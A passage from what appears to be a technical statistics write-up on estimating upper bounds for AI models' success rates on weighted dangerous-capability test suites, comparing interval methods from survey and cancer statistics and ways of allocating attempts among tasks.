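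If all tasks have the same number of attempts and the same weight, a bound that holds when they share the same success rate also holds when their rates differ. This is because, for a given average success rate, total failure is most likely when every task has that same rate. This argument works only for zero successes. In *Confidence Intervals for Average Success Probabilities*, Mattner and Tasto (2015) show that the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits, the standard exact limits for a count of successes, are not always valid when success probabilities differ. They derive the tightest one-sided limits for that case, and *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) gives simple versions.

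Putting a low upper bound on a success rate takes many attempts, and with fewer, failure on every attempt can be weak evidence. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful output across 520 independent prompts. That result would also do little to show that the rate was 0.05% rather than 0.1%, since it is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

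The bound also applies only to the testing procedure the evaluator used. Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. If it rarely succeeds there, its failure on a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks the capability. Evaluators can also overcount attempts. When an expert writes a hundred prompts, each in response to the model's last answer, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one attempt.

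### The effective-sample-size shortcut

When tasks have repeated attempts or unequal weights, a common shortcut is to replace n in the bound with the effective sample size. In Example B, the weights alone reduce the effective sample size of the 200 attempts to 100, so the bound rises from 1.5% to 3.0%.

Kaur calls putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula a "first-order heuristic". An effective sample size describes the variance of an estimate, but the zero-success bound depends on the probability that every attempt fails. Two evaluations can have the same variance but different probabilities of total failure. Kaur therefore advises against the substitution and recommends a beta-binomial model for clustered attempts.

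A safety test in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how much the unit of analysis matters. Of the 328 prompts, four led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. According to Kaur, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

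Suppose instead that all 1,640 responses had been harmless. The bound on the rate per response would be 0.18% for those 328 prompts. For a wider population of prompts, 0.18% would be right only if ρ were 0. If ρ were 1, the five responses to a prompt would count as one, and the bound would rise to 0.9%.

A beta-binomial model covers the values in between. In the form that *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* uses, each task has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Let μ be the mean of that distribution, s = (1 − ρ)/ρ and b = s(1 − μ). The chance that a task fails all m attempts is then

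Π (b + j)/(s + j), for j from 0 to m − 1

Multiplying these chances over all tasks and setting the result to 5% gives the bound on μ.

For twenty equally weighted tasks with ten attempts each and a ρ of 0.3, the shortcut gives a bound of 5.4% and the beta-binomial model gives 3.4%. Under the design effect, ten attempts on a task count as 2.7 independent ones, but for this bound they are worth about 4.3. With equal weights, equal attempts and the correct ρ, the shortcut never makes the bound too low at low success rates, because the chance of at least one success on a task is never lower than the design effect implies. With unequal weights, the shortcut can make the bound too low.

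### The exact bound for a weighted suite

If the claim covers only the tasks in the suite, the evaluator can calculate an exact bound without knowing ρ. Each task has its own success probability p_i, and m_i counts only scored attempts. The evaluator can't rule out a set of success probabilities if it would produce total failure at least 5% of the time. The bound is the highest weighted success rate among all such sets:

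maximise Σ W_i p_i, subject to Π (1 − p_i)^(m_i) ≥ 0.05

Suppose some set of task success probabilities would make every attempt fail more than 5% of the time. After total failure, a valid 95% method can't report an upper bound below the weighted success rate for that set. If it did, and those probabilities were the true ones, the bound would be wrong every time all attempts failed, which is more than 5% of the time.

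Survey statisticians use the same principle for samples drawn from several groups. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* describes a 1996 method by Wendell and Schmee that considers every way of dividing the successes among the groups and takes the worst case. That search becomes impractical beyond about three groups, but the problem has a short solution when there are no successes. In related work in software engineering, Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993) examined upper bounds for program errors weighted by their cost in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*.

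To solve the problem, let q_i = −ln(1 − p_i). The constraint then becomes Σ m_i q_i ≤ 3, to a close approximation. Since p_i is never larger than q_i,

Σ W_i p_i ≤ Σ (W_i/m_i) × m_i q_i ≤ 3 × the largest W_i/m_i

The bound is therefore at most about three times the largest weight per attempt. At low success rates, p_i and q_i are nearly equal, so the bound is close to that maximum. The tasks with the most weight per attempt determine the bound, and the total number of attempts does not appear in the formula.

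The exact solution sets each success probability to

p_i = 1 − λm_i/W_i

or to zero if that is negative. The evaluator adjusts λ until the chance of total failure is exactly 5%, which a spreadsheet can do by trial and error.

### Example B with no successes

In Example B, the weight per attempt is 0.15/10, or 0.015, for a heavy task and 0.0025 for a light task, so the worst case puts all the undetected ability in the four heavy tasks. These have 40 attempts in total. Each heavy task could have a success rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, while the light tasks have a rate of zero. The heavy tasks hold 60% of the weight, so the bound is 0.6 × 7.2%, or 4.3%.

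The table compares this with the cruder methods. Its last column covers the version of Example B in which each heavy task has only four scored attempts.

| Method | Ten attempts on every task | Four attempts on each heavy task |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling all attempts | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Effective sample size, ρ = 0 | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Exact bound | 4.3% | 10.2% |
| Three times the largest weight per attempt | 4.5% | 11.2% |

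Losing 24 of the 200 attempts barely changes the pooled bound, but it more than doubles the exact one.

The lower figures in the table are not valid 95% bounds. Suppose the model passes 5% of attempts on heavy tasks and none on light ones, so its weighted rate is 3%. It would fail all 200 attempts 13% of the time, and each time the shortcut would give a bound just below the true rate. If the model instead passes 2.5% of attempts on heavy tasks, its weighted rate is 1.5%. It would then fail every attempt 36% of the time, and the pooled bound would be slightly too low each time.

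The 160 failures on light tasks do not lower the exact bound. An evaluator could show this by also reporting the bound for the heavy tasks alone, which is 7.2% with ten attempts on each task and 17.1% with four. These figures may be more useful than the weighted bound because they don't depend on the heavy tasks' weight.

Calculating a bound for each task and then averaging the bounds is valid with a suitable adjustment, but the result is much looser than necessary. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* describes a version by Wright that raises the confidence level of each bound so that all of them hold at once 95% of the time. For Example B this gives a bound of 45%, ten times the exact one. The bound is this loose because it allows for every task to have a 45% success rate at once, although a model that capable would almost never fail all 200 attempts.

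Unequal attempts matter even when the task weights are equal. If the model in Example A had failed all 60 attempts, the pooled bound would be 4.9%, while the exact bound on the task-average rate would be 12.9%. Each attempt on the five tasks with two attempts has five times the weight of an attempt on the other tasks. The model could have a success rate of 26% on each of those five tasks, and the 50 failures on the other tasks would provide no evidence against this.

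The approximation of three times the largest weight per attempt is too high when one task has very few attempts. If one heavy task in Example B had two attempts and all the others had ten, the approximation would give 22.5%, but the exact bound would be 11.6%. The two differ because no task can add more than its own weight to the score. A task with no scored attempts adds its full weight to the bound. If one heavy task had none, the bound would be 15% for that task plus 4.3% for the rest, or 19.3%.

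### Claims about a population of tasks

The 4.3% bound applies to the average success rate that unlimited further attempts on these twenty tasks would show, with the same weights and test conditions. A claim about new tasks must also allow for the chance that the suite happened to contain unusually hard ones.

That chance is considerable when only four tasks are heavy. If the model could reliably do half of all possible heavy tasks, there would be a 6% chance that four chosen at random were all beyond it.

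With a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size of Example B is 27.0, or 21.5 with four attempts on each heavy task. The shortcut turns these into bounds of 10.5% and 13.0%. The beta-binomial model can give quite different answers, depending on whether heavy and light tasks have the same average success rate:

| Bound for new tasks, ρ = 0.3 | Ten attempts on every task | Four attempts on each heavy task |
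|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| Beta-binomial, same average for heavy and light tasks | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Beta-binomial, separate averages | 9.9% | 15.2% |

If heavy and light tasks have the same average, failures on light tasks are also evidence about heavy ones, and the weights don't affect the bound. If their averages are separate, nearly all the evidence has to come from the four heavy tasks. Separate averages are the safer assumption because threat weights are often related to difficulty. The shortcut happens to come close to the separate-averages answer when every task has ten attempts, but it is too low when the heavy tasks have four attempts each.

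All of these figures depend on ρ, which the evaluator can't estimate from failures alone. In Example B, the shortcut's result ranges from 3.0% when ρ is 0 to 26% when ρ is 1. If no task in the population has a success rate above 5%, ρ can't be above 0.05. A high ρ therefore implies that the model does well on at least a few tasks. For a dangerous capability, this is the possibility the evaluator most needs to consider. An evaluator could report the bound for several values of ρ alongside the exact bound for the suite.

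### The Fay–Feuer interval

Cancer statisticians also work with weighted rates based on few or no cases. To compare populations with different age structures, they multiply the cancer rate in each age group by that group's share of a standard population. The weight of a single case is the group's share divided by the person-years observed in that group, which corresponds to W_i/m_i in an AI evaluation.

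*Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates* (Fay and Feuer, 1997) treats the number of cases in each age group as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare events, and approximates the uncertainty in the weighted rate with a gamma distribution. For the upper limit, the method allows for one additional case. Since that case could fall in any age group, the method gives it the largest weight, w_M, which adds w_M to the observed rate and w_M² to its estimated variance.

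When every attempt fails, the upper limit is 3.0 × w_M for a one-sided 95% bound, or 3.69 × w_M for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, where w_M is the largest weight per attempt. In Example B, the one-sided bound is 4.5%, or 11.2% with four attempts on each heavy task.

One of Fay and Feuer's examples shows how a single sparse group can largely determine the result. They calculated the rate of Down syndrome in Michigan births between 1950 and 1964, adjusted for the mother's age. There were 740 cases among children born fifth or later in their families. Mothers under 20 had only 327 such children, with no cases, but each of those births had 32 times the weight of a birth in the next most heavily weighted group. The adjusted rate was 75.5 per 100,000. Two other methods gave upper limits near 84, and the Fay–Feuer method gave 188.

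Fay and Feuer then simulated similar data 10,000 times, with a realistic rate for the youngest mothers. The upper limits from the other two methods were below the true rate in 16% and 20% of runs, which should have happened in at most 2.5%. The Fay–Feuer limit was never too low, so it was more cautious than necessary. In 500 further simulations with less extreme weights, the Fay–Feuer intervals were only about 10% longer on average than those of the other methods.

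To reduce this caution, Tiwari, Clegg and Zou (2006) proposed a modified interval in *Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates* that was more efficient in their simulations. It uses averages over the weights instead of the largest weight, according to SAS's *The STDRATE Procedure*. After total failure in Example B, it would give a one-sided bound of about 1.9%, which is too low to be valid. A model that passed 4% of attempts on the heavy tasks would have a weighted rate of 2.4%, above that bound, yet it would fail all 200 attempts 20% of the time. Fay and Feuer had tested a different average of the weights and found that the intervals became too short as the weights grew more unequal.

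### The Korn–Graubard interval

Health surveys often use a more developed form of the effective-sample-size shortcut, the interval from *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998). *kg nchs* (Ward, 2019) sets out the steps. The analyst divides p̂(1 − p̂) by the estimated variance of p̂ to get an effective sample size, then adjusts it for the limited number of sampled clusters. Multiplying the adjusted size by p̂ gives an effective number of successes. The analyst then enters both numbers into the Clopper–Pearson formula.

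When every attempt fails, the effective sample size is zero divided by zero. Franco, Little and colleagues (2014), in *Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, left such results out of their simulations because including them would require "arbitrary fix-ups". The US National Center for Health Statistics tells analysts to use the actual sample size instead and flag the estimate for expert review (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*).

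That convention can make the upper limit much too low. In one of Ward's examples, none of 376 doctor's visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved congestive heart failure, and the upper limit was 0.98%. For 440 visits by older Hispanic women, some of which involved heart failure, the effective sample size was 119. If the men's visits had the same design effect, their upper limit would be about 3.6%.

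In Example B, the convention gives the pooled bound of 1.5%, which does not depend on the weights. If even one attempt succeeds, the weights affect the limit again. The next table shows one-sided 95% limits, calculated with the Korn–Graubard interval without its adjustment for the number of clusters.

| Result in Example B | Fay–Feuer | Korn–Graubard |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | 4.5% | 1.5% |
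| One success, on a light task | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| One success, on a heavy task | 7.1% | 7.0% |

The Korn–Graubard limit falls after a success on a light task, even though the success is evidence of more ability. The estimated variance now comes entirely from a lightly weighted task, so the effective sample size rises to 399, twice the number of attempts. Parker and colleagues cap it at the number of attempts, which would make the limit 1.9%. That is still far too low, because the interval again doesn't account for uncertainty about the success rates on the heavy tasks.

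*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) compares Korn–Graubard and Fay–Feuer intervals in simulated surveys, with the Fay–Feuer interval adapted to yes/no results. The simulations varied how unequal the weights were and which groups had the disease. When 0.5% of people had the disease, mostly in the most heavily weighted groups, and the CV of the weights was above 4, nominal 95% Korn–Graubard intervals contained the true rate less than 60% of the time. The Fay–Feuer intervals contained it more than 95% of the time throughout, but with very unequal weights they were often two or three times as wide as the Korn–Graubard intervals.

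Example B is less extreme, since its attempt weights have a CV of 1, or about 1.8 with four attempts on each heavy task. Bayer and colleagues don't always favour the wider interval either. Their simulations suggested that the narrower one might be reasonable for a survey of undiagnosed COVID-19 infections by Kalish and colleagues, who had estimated that 6.1% of Hispanic adults had been infected. When Bayer and colleagues recalculated the interval for that estimate, the upper limit was 11.8% with a Korn–Graubard method and 20.0% with a Fay–Feuer one.

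When every attempt on a weighted suite fails, the exact bound is easy to calculate, so an evaluator needs neither method. If the model has a few successes, the Fay–Feuer interval is the safer choice, especially when none of them are on heavily weighted tasks. The evaluator should also compare that interval with the exact bound for the tasks with no successes, since a dangerous capability may be concentrated in those tasks.

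## How should attempts be divided among tasks?

In Example A, the evaluator lost precision by using unequal attempts and gained nothing. But unequal attempts can be a good design, because results are noisier on some tasks and some tasks count for more in the score. The best division depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support, since the division that gives the narrowest margin of error around a score can be a poor way to show that a model lacks a capability.

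### Neyman allocation

For a fixed suite, the variance of the weighted rate is Σ W_i²σ_i²/m_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of a single attempt on task i, or √(p_i(1 − p_i)). One more attempt on task i lowers the variance by

W_i²σ_i² / [m_i(m_i + 1)]

If this gain is larger on one task than on another, moving an attempt to the task with the larger gain lowers the variance. At the best division the gains are therefore about equal, which makes W_iσ_i/m_i the same for every task:

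m_i ∝ W_i σ_i

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this rule for surveys in 1934. It gives a variance of (ΣW_iσ_i)²/n. To get whole numbers of attempts, the evaluator gives every task one attempt, then gives each further attempt to the task where it reduces the variance most. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that this procedure is exactly optimal for every total number of attempts.

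Suppose the model in Example B passes 20% of attempts on heavy tasks and 60% on light ones. The standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.49, so a heavy task should get 4.9 times as many attempts as a light one. With 200 attempts, that means about 28 on each heavy task and five or six on each light one. This division lowers the standard error to 3.1 points, from 4.1 with equal attempts per task. An evaluator who divided attempts equally would need about 350 of them to reach 3.1 points.

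Attempts can also differ in cost. If an attempt on task i costs c_i, the quantity to equalise is the gain per unit of cost, and the rule becomes

m_i ∝ W_i σ_i / √c_i

If attempts on heavy tasks cost four times as much as attempts on light ones, the ratio of 4.9 drops to about 2.4. An evaluator can also assign attempts one at a time, always to the task where the next attempt reduces variance most per unit of cost. Wright (2019) gives a simple proof that, whenever the money runs out, no other division at the same cost or less has a lower variance.

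### Small pilots

The evaluator doesn't know the tasks' standard deviations, σ_i, before running them. Estimating them from a small pilot and using the estimates in Neyman's formula can do worse than dividing attempts equally. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied experiments that divide people between a treatment group and a control group. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, Neyman's formula beat an equal split only if one group's standard deviation was more than 1.43 times the other's. With a pilot of 50, the ratio had to exceed 1.23.

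Standard deviations differ much more between AI tasks, from 0.5 at a success rate of 50% to 0.1 at 1%, so there is more to gain. But pass/fail pilots often give a standard deviation estimate of exactly zero. A task with a true success rate of 10% fails five pilot attempts in a row 59% of the time, and the formula then assigns it no further attempts. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) likewise attributes the losses in two-group experiments to trusting a variance estimate that is small only by chance. In tests by Morikawa and colleagues, rules that used the pilot estimates directly could be more than ten times worse after a sparse pilot.

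### Two-stage Speculative Evaluation

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, designed a two-stage method that starts with a pilot. Before the first run, the evaluator uses only the number of tasks and the budget to set the pilot's size and its weight in the final score. If the budget allows an average of 16 attempts per task, the pilot uses six attempts per task and has a weight of 0.35. If it allows an average of 64, the pilot uses about 16 and has a weight of 0.22.

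After the pilot, a hierarchical model estimates each task's variance. It assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, as in the zero-success bound for new tasks, and learns the distribution's mean μ and the intraclass correlation ρ from all the pilot results together. Let k = (1 − ρ)/ρ. For a task with s successes in m pilot attempts, the expected variance of a fresh attempt is

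(μk + s)[(1 − μ)k + m − s] / [(k + m)(k + m + 1)]

The method averages this estimate over all plausible values of μ and ρ, and the result is never zero. With μ = 0.3, ρ = 0.5 and four pilot attempts, the estimated standard deviation is 0.22 for a task the model failed all four times and 0.45 for a task it passed twice. The first task therefore gets about half as many further attempts as the second, whereas the plug-in formula would give the first task none.

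In the second stage, every task gets at least one fresh attempt, and the rest go wherever the estimated gain is largest. The final score is

w × (pilot score) + (1 − w) × (score from fresh attempts)

where w is the pilot's weight. Both scores are averages of per-task success rates.

This estimate is unbiased even though the pilot results determine how many second-stage attempts each task gets. The pilot has a fixed number of attempts, so its score is right on average. The number of fresh attempts on each task is set after the pilot and before any of them run, so each task's fresh success rate is also unbiased, whatever the pilot showed. A combination of the two scores is therefore unbiased if w doesn't depend on the results.

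Pooling the pilot and fresh attempts on each task would bias the estimate. Suppose a task with a true success rate of 10% gets two pilot attempts, followed by eight more if the two results differ and one more if they agree. The average over all its attempts has an expected value of 6.6%, because a pass in the pilot usually leads to eight more attempts, which dilute it, while two failures lead to only one. If the pilot average and the fresh average are instead combined with a fixed weight w, the expected value is 10%.

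Shen and colleagues give every task equal weight in the score. An evaluator with threat weights could multiply each task's estimated standard deviation by its weight W_i before dividing the attempts, and the estimate would still be unbiased by the same argument.

### The test on 107 profiles

Shen and colleagues tested the method on six Qwen models and 18 groups of problems in mathematics, science and programming. They generated 1,024 responses per model to each of 1,418 problems and treated the resulting pass rates as the true ones. They excluded one of the 108 benchmark–model pairs because its pass rates were all exactly 0% or 100%, which left 107 profiles. For each profile, they simulated 8,192 pilots at each of four budgets.

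| Average attempts per task | Reduction in variance, two-stage method | Reduction with plug-in estimates | Reduction with known success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.8% | 5.7% | 59.3% |
| 16 | 19.9% | 7.4% | 60.1% |
| 32 | 27.0% | 8.1% | 60.5% |
| 64 | 33.6% | 8.5% | 60.7% |

All reductions are relative to equal attempts. The plug-in version did worse even though Shen and colleagues tuned its pilot size and weight on the test profiles. At 64 attempts per task, the two-stage method makes the margin of error about 19% narrower. Matching that precision with equal attempts would take an average of 107 per task.

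The method did worse than equal attempts on one profile, Qwen3.5-4B on 100 mathematics problems. Its variance was 2.4% higher at 16 attempts per task and 0.4% higher at 32. The success rates of 96 of the 100 problems were below 20% or above 80%, and the pilot was too short to show reliably which of them had noisier results. Dividing attempts using the true success rates would have reduced the variance by about 23%.

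A pilot also takes time, because the remaining attempts can't be divided among tasks until the slowest pilot attempt has finished. At eight attempts per task, waiting for the pilot made the evaluation 34% longer. Shen and colleagues cut the increase to 11% by starting likely second-stage attempts early and discarding those that the final division did not include. This was still slower than dividing attempts equally and running enough extra ones to match the precision. At 16 or more attempts per task, the two-stage method saved time overall. These timings exclude grading, which can be slow for agent tasks.

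### Adaptive Bayesian allocation

An evaluator can also decide after each result where the next attempt goes. In Morikawa and colleagues' method, the evaluator keeps a probability distribution for each group's variance, draws one value from each, and samples next from the group with the largest gain under those values. Because the draws are random, a group with a small estimated variance can still be sampled again. Shen and colleagues adapted this method to pass/fail tasks and found it almost as precise as their own, with 11.4% lower variance-type error than equal attempts at eight attempts per task and 32.8% lower at 64. However, the evaluator has to wait for each result before choosing the next attempt, and the final score can be biased because results influence the number of attempts.

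Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate a different quantity, the number of tasks with a success rate above a chosen threshold, such as 90%. They direct each attempt to the task expected to most reduce the uncertainty about that number. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43% to 44% fewer attempts than cycling through the tasks in order. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it saved 54% to 84% of attempts with thresholds of 80% or lower, but gave no clear gain with a threshold of 95%. The model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time, and confirming that for each of them took many attempts under any method.

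The choice of threshold matters for dangerous capabilities. With a threshold of 5% and a flat prior, a task that a model has failed in all five attempts still has a 74% chance of having a success rate above the threshold, which is a reason to keep testing it. Minimising the variance of the average score is a much weaker reason to do so. As with optstop, the conclusions depend on the prior.

When the aim is instead to keep the largest error on any single item small, as in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026), attempts should be proportional to σ_i² rather than σ_i.

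### Inability claims

Variance-based rules are poorly suited to supporting claims that a model can't do something, because they give few attempts to tasks the model failed throughout the pilot. In a threat-weighted suite, those may be the tasks that matter most. In Shen and colleagues' test, the plug-in version typically gave such tasks only the one compulsory fresh attempt.

Suppose an evaluator starts Example B with a pilot of four attempts per task, which leaves 120 attempts to divide. In the pilot, the model fails every attempt on the heavy tasks and passes two of four on each light task. The next table compares two variance-based divisions with two that ignore the pilot. The hierarchical row uses the earlier values μ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5 and includes the threat weights. The standard errors treat the attempt counts as fixed and assume true success rates of 0% on heavy tasks and 50% on light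 tasks. The bounds assume that the model continues to fail the heavy tasks.

| Division | Attempts per heavy task | Attempts per light task | Standard error of the score (points) | 95% bound on heavy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in variances | 5 | 11.3 | 1.5 | 13.9% |
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 7.2% |
| Hierarchical variances | 16.5 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 4.4% |
| Proportional to task weight | 30 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.5% |

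The plug-in division gives the smallest standard error but by far the weakest evidence about the heavily weighted tasks. The hierarchical estimate reduces this conflict, but dividing attempts in proportion to task weight gives a much lower bound.

If the model fails every attempt on the whole suite, weight-proportional allocation is the best possible division. The exact zero-success bound depends mainly on the largest weight per attempt, W_i/m_i, and setting m_i = nW_i makes this equal for every task. The bound then becomes

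1 − 0.05^(1/n)

as if all n attempts were independent and equally weighted. No division can do better. The model might have this same success rate on every task, in which case it would fail all n attempts exactly 5% of the time however the evaluator divided them.

In Example B, allocating the same 200 attempts according to weight gives each heavy task 30 and each light task five. This lowers the exact bound from 4.3% to 1.5%. With equal attempts per task, an evaluator would need 30 on each, or 600 in all, to reach 1.5%.

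Software testers have a similar rule called proportional sampling, in which they test each part of a program's input range in proportion to its size. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier proofs showed this is at least as likely to find a fault as random testing, however the tester divides up the inputs. In AI capability estimates, a success on a dangerous task corresponds to a fault.

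Weight-proportional allocation can also give a precise score when the model has some successes. If the model passes 20% of attempts on heavy tasks and 60% on light ones, this allocation gives a standard error of 3.1 points, the same to one decimal place as Neyman allocation. The two rules divide attempts identically when every task has the same standard deviation. They differ most when the heavy tasks have very low success rates, which is also when an inability claim is most likely to be at issue.

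An evaluator who wants both a low bound and a precise score can first set a minimum number of attempts per task. The exact bound is at most about three times the largest weight per attempt (a task's weight divided by its number of attempts), so 23 attempts on each heavy task and four on each light one guarantee a bound below 2% if every attempt fails. These minimums use 156 attempts and leave 44 to divide according to variance.

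This all assumes the claim is about a weighted average. If an attack requires all four of its steps, the model's success rate on the whole attack can't exceed its rate on any one step, so many failures on one step are stronger evidence of a low overall rate than a few failures on each. Engineers face similar questions when they test the components of a system. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) considers a system of three components that fails only if at least two of them fail. Testing all three supports a stronger claim than spending the same number of tests on two. Finding the exact best plan for an arbitrary system is computationally hard.

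### More attempts or more tasks

A better division of attempts improves the precision of a claim about new tasks much less. With ρ = 0.3, weight-proportional allocation halves the within-task term of the variance in Example B, from 0.0070 to 0.0035, as doubling the attempts on every task would. But the between-task term stays at 0.03, so the effective sample size rises only from 27.0 to 29.9. More attempts cannot raise it above 33.3, the effective number of tasks (10) divided by ρ.

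The zero-success bound for new tasks improves more, falling from 9.9% to 6.6% in the beta-binomial model with separate averages for heavy and light tasks. The 6.6% bound is still more than four times the bound for the suite, and it depends on the assumed ρ.

Adding tasks raises the ceiling by an amount that depends on the kind of task added. Throughout the next table, the heavy tasks together have 60% of the total weight, and the evaluator divides 200 attempts among all tasks in proportion to weight.

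| Suite | Effective number of tasks | Ceiling on effective sample size | Effective sample size with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heavy tasks, 16 light | 10 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| 4 heavy tasks, 32 light | 10.5 | 35.1 | 31.3 |
| 8 heavy tasks, 16 light | 18.2 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Adding four heavy tasks helps far more than adding sixteen light ones. The evaluator doesn't need extra attempts, since each of the eight heavy tasks can have 15 attempts instead of 30. The exact bound for the enlarged suite is still 1.5%. The new tasks have to be different from the existing four, because variants of those would add much less.

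If adding tasks required no extra resources, an evaluator making a claim about new tasks should run as many tasks as possible, with one attempt at each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 attempts in total and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

But someone has to write and check each task. Zhou and colleagues include that cost. If a new task costs c_t and an attempt costs c_a, the best number of attempts per task, for equally weighted tasks, is

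√[(1 − ρ)/ρ × c_t/c_a]

For their programming problems, five attempts would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as an attempt. The exact number of attempts matters little. If problems were ten times more expensive, using five attempts would make the margin of error only 1.3% wider than using the best number, and if they were ten times cheaper, 9% wider. With a ρ of 0.3 and the original cost ratio, the best number would be about 14. Long agent runs lower the ratio, so they favour fewer attempts on more tasks.

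Even then, repeating some tasks is useful because a single attempt can't show how much results vary within a task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, show that not every task needs repeating. They wanted to estimate the average result of five planned runs on each of 880 programming problems. Limited to 1,100 runs, they ran every problem once and a random 220 of them a second time, choosing all the runs before seeing any results. If the paired runs seldom disagree, the unseen runs probably agree with the observed ones too, which allows a narrower interval. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs chosen at random from the whole plan. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.
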